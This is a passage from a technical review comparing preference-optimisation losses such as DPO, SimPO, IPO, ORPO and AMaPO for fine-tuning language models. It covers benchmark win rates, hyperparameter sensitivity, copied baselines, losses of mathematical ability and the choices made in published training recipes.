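The unlikelihood penalty didn't help even at its best weight, which was so small that the loss was nearly plain DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, SimNPO gained 4.5 points over DPO, and on Gemma-2-9B it reached 78.22%, compared with 66.90% for DPO and 74.90% for α-DPO. Sun searched for the settings that scored best on that same benchmark, which probably inflates these gains somewhat.

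The penalty may not protect fluency, since a greedy answer is often good English. It might help by counteracting the squeezing effect, because a greedy answer consists of the reference model's most likely tokens. But Sun did not measure perplexity or repetition, and left open how to tell which greedy answers should be penalized and which are worth keeping.

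## How the methods compare when trained on the same data

Meng and colleagues published a comparison that many later papers build on, training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in two set-ups. In the base set-up, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model on UltraChat, a collection of 200,000 conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback's existing pairs, which contain answers from other models. In the instruct set-up, they started from the released chat model and used it to generate five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. They used PairRM, a small ranking model, to select the best and worst answers.

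### The 2024 SimPO comparison

Each model trained for one pass through the data, with a separate search over four learning rates for each loss. Like the other methods, ORPO started from the SFT model, which worked better than starting from the pre-trained model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own.

| Training | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama base | Llama instruct |
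|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, and DPO beat the other five losses every time. The standard deviation of a single win rate was 0.9 to 1.4 points, so sampling error from the 805 questions is too small to explain SimPO's lead. That error doesn't include variation between training runs or luck in the search for good settings.

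The methods ranked differently on Arena-Hard. With Mistral instruct, CPO came first at 22.6%, ahead of SimPO at 21.0%, and DPO dropped from near the top to near the bottom, at 16.3%. CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard did not correct for length. MT-Bench scores barely differed between methods. With Llama instruct and GPT-4 Turbo as judge, every loss in the table scored between 6.7 and 7.0 out of ten.

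Meng and colleagues also tried more hyperparameter settings for SimPO than for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances to score well. They tried three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. If they ran every combination with every learning rate, they tested 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

### What remains after tuning β

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched more widely. They trained eight losses from the same SFT model, with at least six values of β for each loss and usually four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The best β depended heavily on the model and the task:

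| Task and model | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Instructions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Instructions, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.05 | 0.005 | 20 |

DPO's default β of 0.1 was best in only one row. At β = 0.003, the gradient weight on a pair halves once the gap between the log-likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses has widened by 366 nats, compared with 11 nats at the default. For IPO with β = 0.001, the target gap is 500 nats above the reference model's gap.

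The SimPO comparison included no β below 0.01 for either loss. On Mistral, IPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.5% in the wider search, against 11.8% in the earlier one. Both studies began with SFT on UltraChat and then used UltraFeedback, but they differed in SFT learning rate and sampling settings, so β may not account for the whole difference. Still, the 12.7-point difference is larger than SimPO's lead over any rival on Mistral in the 2024 table.

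#### Pairwise and pointwise losses

With all eight losses tuned, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the main difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of y+ and y−. A pointwise loss scores each response separately. Two of the pointwise losses are new here:

- Cal-DPO adds squared terms to the DPO loss that pull each response's log-likelihood ratio towards its own target.
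- ASFT uses −log p₊ − log(1 − p₋), where p is one divided by the response's perplexity. The second term is an unlikelihood penalty on the average token probability of y−.

The table gives Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
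| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

The SFT model scored 2.6%. The confidence intervals extend 1.5 to 2 points either way, so the order within the pairwise group and DPO's lead over APO-zero could both be due to chance. The split between pairwise and pointwise losses is more convincing, because every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on Mistral 7B.

A permutation test on the eight 8B scores gave p = 0.014, the smallest value possible with this test, because there are only 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. However, the test treats the methods as the sample, and four losses per group is a small sample.

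With the 3B model, the win rates of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, with APO-zero, a pointwise loss, the highest. ASFT had a win rate of 87.2%. The mathematics tests needed no judge because their answers can be checked. On these tests, pairwise losses did better with the 14B model, but the two groups were about equal with the 7B model.

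Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. A pointwise loss can fall when all the scores for a prompt shift together, even if their order stays the same, whereas such a shift doesn't change a pairwise loss. The waste should matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has spare capacity on easy tasks and can't learn the difficult pairs in very hard ones with either loss.

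This explanation fits NCA less well. NCA's best β on the 8B model was 0.0003. At that β, if y+ has become 100 nats less likely and y− 300 nats less likely, NCA pushes y+ up only 9% harder than it pushes y− down, so it behaves almost like a linear pairwise loss. On the same pair, DPO at its own best β has reduced its push by 29%. NCA may therefore do worse partly because its push hardly weakens on pairs the model has already learned.

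#### Unlikelihood with a temperature

The standard ASFT loss has no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β that multiplies the log-odds of each response, so β = 1 gives the original loss. Tuning β raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points, to 87.2%, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate on the 8B model by 8.3 points. ORPO gained 7.0 and 3.5 points from the same change.

ASFT performed best on summaries at β = 0.001, where the loss has lost most of its resemblance to unlikelihood training. At β = 1, ASFT pushes the log-odds of pair A's preferred response up with force 0.67 and those of the rejected response down with force 0.14. At β = 0.001, the two forces are practically equal, and the downward push no longer fades as the rejected response becomes unlikely. The result is therefore evidence for using a steady contrast between the two responses rather than a penalty that fades.

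#### A separate SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested whether ORPO benefits from combining SFT and preference training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on UltraFeedback, using its preferred responses as the SFT data.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO from the pre-trained model | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
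| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Doing SFT first helped ORPO only when the preference stage dropped the SFT term. ORPO then performed about as well as DPO, so the odds ratio had not caused its weaker results. Meng and colleagues had also found that adding an SFT loss to SimPO lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

With only 5% to 10% of UltraChat for SFT, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. Below 5%, DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, ASFT overtook both ORPO and SimPO, so a weak SFT model can change the ranking. These runs kept the settings that had worked best with all the SFT data, and those settings may not suit a weaker SFT model.

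### Two methods that adapt the margin

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, describe each existing loss by the margin it subtracts from the difference in scores. They argue that DPO trains too strongly on pairs the model already ranks correctly and too weakly on pairs it ranks incorrectly.

Their method starts from SimPO's score difference, d = β(a₊ − a₋), and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation s of d over the current batch:

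1. If d is above the mean, the margin is zero.
2. If d is below the mean, the method computes u = μ(μ − d)/s and sets the margin to βe^u.

With β = 2, pair A has d = 1.8 and pair B has d = −1. Suppose the batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Pair A gets no margin, so its gradient weight is 0.14, compared with 0.31 in SimPO with γ = 1. Pair B gets a margin of 5.4, so its weight is nearly 1, compared with 0.88 in SimPO.

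The margin jumps at the mean, from at least β for a pair just below it to zero for a pair just above it. The formula also works as intended only if the mean is positive. If the mean is negative, as it could be early in training, the pairs above it get the margins and the worst-ranked pairs get none.

In their study of mutual information, Liao and colleagues used the same models and data to test RMiPO, which sets each pair's margin based on how much the prompt raises the likelihood of each response. The next table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from both papers. SimPER, another recent method, has no β or margin and raises the inverse perplexity of y+ while lowering that of y−.

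| Method | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama base | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| α-DPO, in the AMaPO paper | 17.2% | 34.2% | 21.7% | 46.6% |
| α-DPO, in the RMiPO paper | 21.0% | 32.3% | 24.6% | 46.6% |
| AMaPO | 24.3% | 34.5% | 26.4% | 46.1% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

#### Reused baselines

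Both papers say their baselines were carefully tuned. However, their AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, SLiC-HF, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO match those in the 2024 SimPO paper to the decimal in all four set-ups, so both papers appear to have copied them. The AMaPO paper also lists an MT-Bench score of 3.3 for the Llama SFT model, which is that model's Arena-Hard win rate in the SimPO paper.

The copied numbers may contain an error too. The SimPO paper gives the Llama base results for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO in two tables, but the same three pairs of AlpacaEval 2 win rates are listed under different methods in each. For example, CPO's length-adjusted win rate is 10.8% in one table and 12.3% in the other.

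Both papers also list a search range for DPO in which the lowest β is 0.01, although Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with lower values. The version of DPO compared with the new methods was therefore probably undertuned.

#### How large is the tuning noise?

Repeated results for the same method give a rough idea:

- α-DPO's win rate differs between the two papers by 3.8, 1.9, 2.9 and 0 points.
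- Liao and colleagues list DPO on Mistral instruct at 26.8% in their main table and 20.3% in a test without length normalisation. DPO has no length normalisation to remove, so the two runs should agree.
- SimPO without length normalisation scored 19.1% on Mistral instruct in the SimPO paper and 30.5% in the RMiPO paper.

RMiPO's lead of 0.6 points over SimPER on Llama instruct means little given differences of this size. The lead is also smaller than the effect of changing RMiPO's own settings. RMiPO needs no search over γ, but its limits of 0.3 and 1.6 are the ends of the range that Meng and colleagues searched for SimPO. Llama instruct results ranged from 47.5% to 50.4% when these limits were changed, and the default limits gave 49.1%.

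Deng and colleagues varied the batch size used to estimate the mean. On Llama base, AMaPO scored 27.9% with 16 pairs, 26.4% with 32 and 22.1% with 64. The last score is no better than SimPO's. On Llama instruct, a version that kept a margin on well-ranked pairs scored 48.6%, compared with 46.1% for the full method. This is evidence against the argument that such pairs should get no margin.

#### Ranking accuracy against win rate

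AMaPO is meant to improve ranking accuracy, which Deng and colleagues measured on RM-Bench. This benchmark includes hard pairs, where the better answer is written in a less attractive style. The Llama base model trained with DPO ranked 91.6% of the easy pairs correctly but only 15.0% of the hard ones. Accuracy on the hard pairs was 23.3% with SimPO and 25.4% with AMaPO. Guessing would get 50%, so all three models were ranking mostly by style.

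A model's ranking accuracy can improve while its answers get worse. As the batch size used to compute AMaPO's mean grew from 16 to 64, ranking accuracy on hard pairs rose from 24.5% to 25.8%, but the win rate fell by almost six points.

### Mathematics, knowledge and fluency

Win rates in chat say little about whether a model has kept its other abilities. Meng and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt:

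| Training | Mistral base | Llama base | Llama instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 28.1% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| RRHF | 4.8% | 44.3% | 66.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7% | 48.8% | 66.6% |
| DPO | 21.8% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| IPO | 27.1% | 22.7% | 58.2% |
| CPO | 33.1% | 46.9% | 67.4% |
| ORPO | 42.2% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| SimPO | 22.2% | 31.5% | 50.7% |

This nearly reverses the ranking from AlpacaEval 2. In their worst cases, on Llama instruct or Llama base, SimPO and DPO lost 15 to 19 points, while SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, which include SFT loss, stayed close to the SFT model or improved on it. RRHF also has an SFT term but collapsed on Mistral base, so the term doesn't always prevent a collapse. Adding SFT loss to SimPO on Llama instruct raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the win rate, as described above.

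The learning rate can matter as much as the loss. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without worked examples.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
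| 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

At half the highest learning rate, the model kept nearly all of its mathematical ability and still gained 18.6 points in chat. A search for the best chat score will choose the last row. The drop in MMLU is also easy to miss, because with five examples in the prompt, the same SimPO model scored 66.5%, barely below the original model's 67.1%.

Gemma-2-9B showed no such trade-off. SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%, while its GSM8K score barely changed, from 87.4% to 88.0%. DPO reached 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 88.5% on GSM8K. The two methods scored about the same on Arena-Hard, with 59.1% for SimPO and 58.9% for DPO.

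Results on other tests of retained ability differ between papers. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, Deng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on Mistral instruct, 37.5% to 22.9%, while Liao and colleagues found that DPO beat SimPO, 51.8 to 46.9. AMaPO ranked mathematical answers about as well as SimPO but did worse on the MATH benchmark in all four set-ups, so a model that can recognise a correct solution evidently can't always write one.

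There is less evidence on fluency, because these comparisons mostly measure win rates, length and benchmark accuracy rather than perplexity or repetition. Tuan and Wang measured perplexity and found that DPO worsened it the most, but they used much smaller models and did not test SimPO or a hinge loss.

### Judges, pairs and starting models

A judge that favours long answers can change which loss scores higher. When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama instruct data with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM, SimPO and DPO tied at 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2. After the scores were adjusted for the judge's estimated preference for length, SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2%, because DPO's answers were 13% longer.

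SimPO training moved Gemma-2-9B from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. This confirms that the training helped, but the leaderboard had no DPO version for comparison.

Changing the labeller made a bigger difference than choosing between DPO and SimPO. It raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate by 7.9 points, SimPO's by 9.0 and IPO's by 11.2. After the change, IPO, SimPO and DPO scored within 1.4 points of each other on Arena-Hard. SimPO also used new settings for this data (β = 10 and γ = 3), which were well outside the original search range.

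The source of the preference pairs also matters. Length normalisation (dividing by response length, as SimPO does) raised DPO's win rate on Mistral base from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's 21.5%, but lowered it on Mistral instruct from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues explain that preferred and rejected responses differ systematically in length in the existing UltraFeedback pairs, used for the base model, but are similar in length in the pairs made from the instruct model's own answers. Much of SimPO's advantage on the existing pairs may therefore come from correcting for length, which doesn't require giving up the reference model.

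The much higher scores in the instruct set-up can't be credited to the model's own answers alone, because the starting models were also stronger and their developers had not disclosed the training methods.

### What published recipes use

Published recipes have not settled on the method that did best in the 2024 comparison. For *Tülu 3*, an open recipe from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO, and chose length-normalised DPO because it performed best in the institute's own tests. The recipe places preference training after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model only when a program can confirm that its answer is right.

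Recipes from 2025 place preference losses differently:

- Olmo 3, also from the Allen Institute, kept the order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for its reasoning models. It paired answers from a stronger and a weaker model, as in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*.
- SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, used anchored preference optimisation and no reinforcement learning.
- Meta trained Llama 4 with light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage to fix remaining problems with response quality.
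- DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Qwen3 models used SFT and reinforcement learning without a DPO stage.

Reinforcement learning is now used for much of the training in mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers and the model benefits from trying new solutions. Preference losses remain useful for tone, style and helpfulness, which are easier to compare than to verify. They also take little compute, because the model doesn't have to generate text during training. In a recipe like Tülu 3's, reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the preference stage, so a loss that does best on chat but harms mathematics could be a poor choice.
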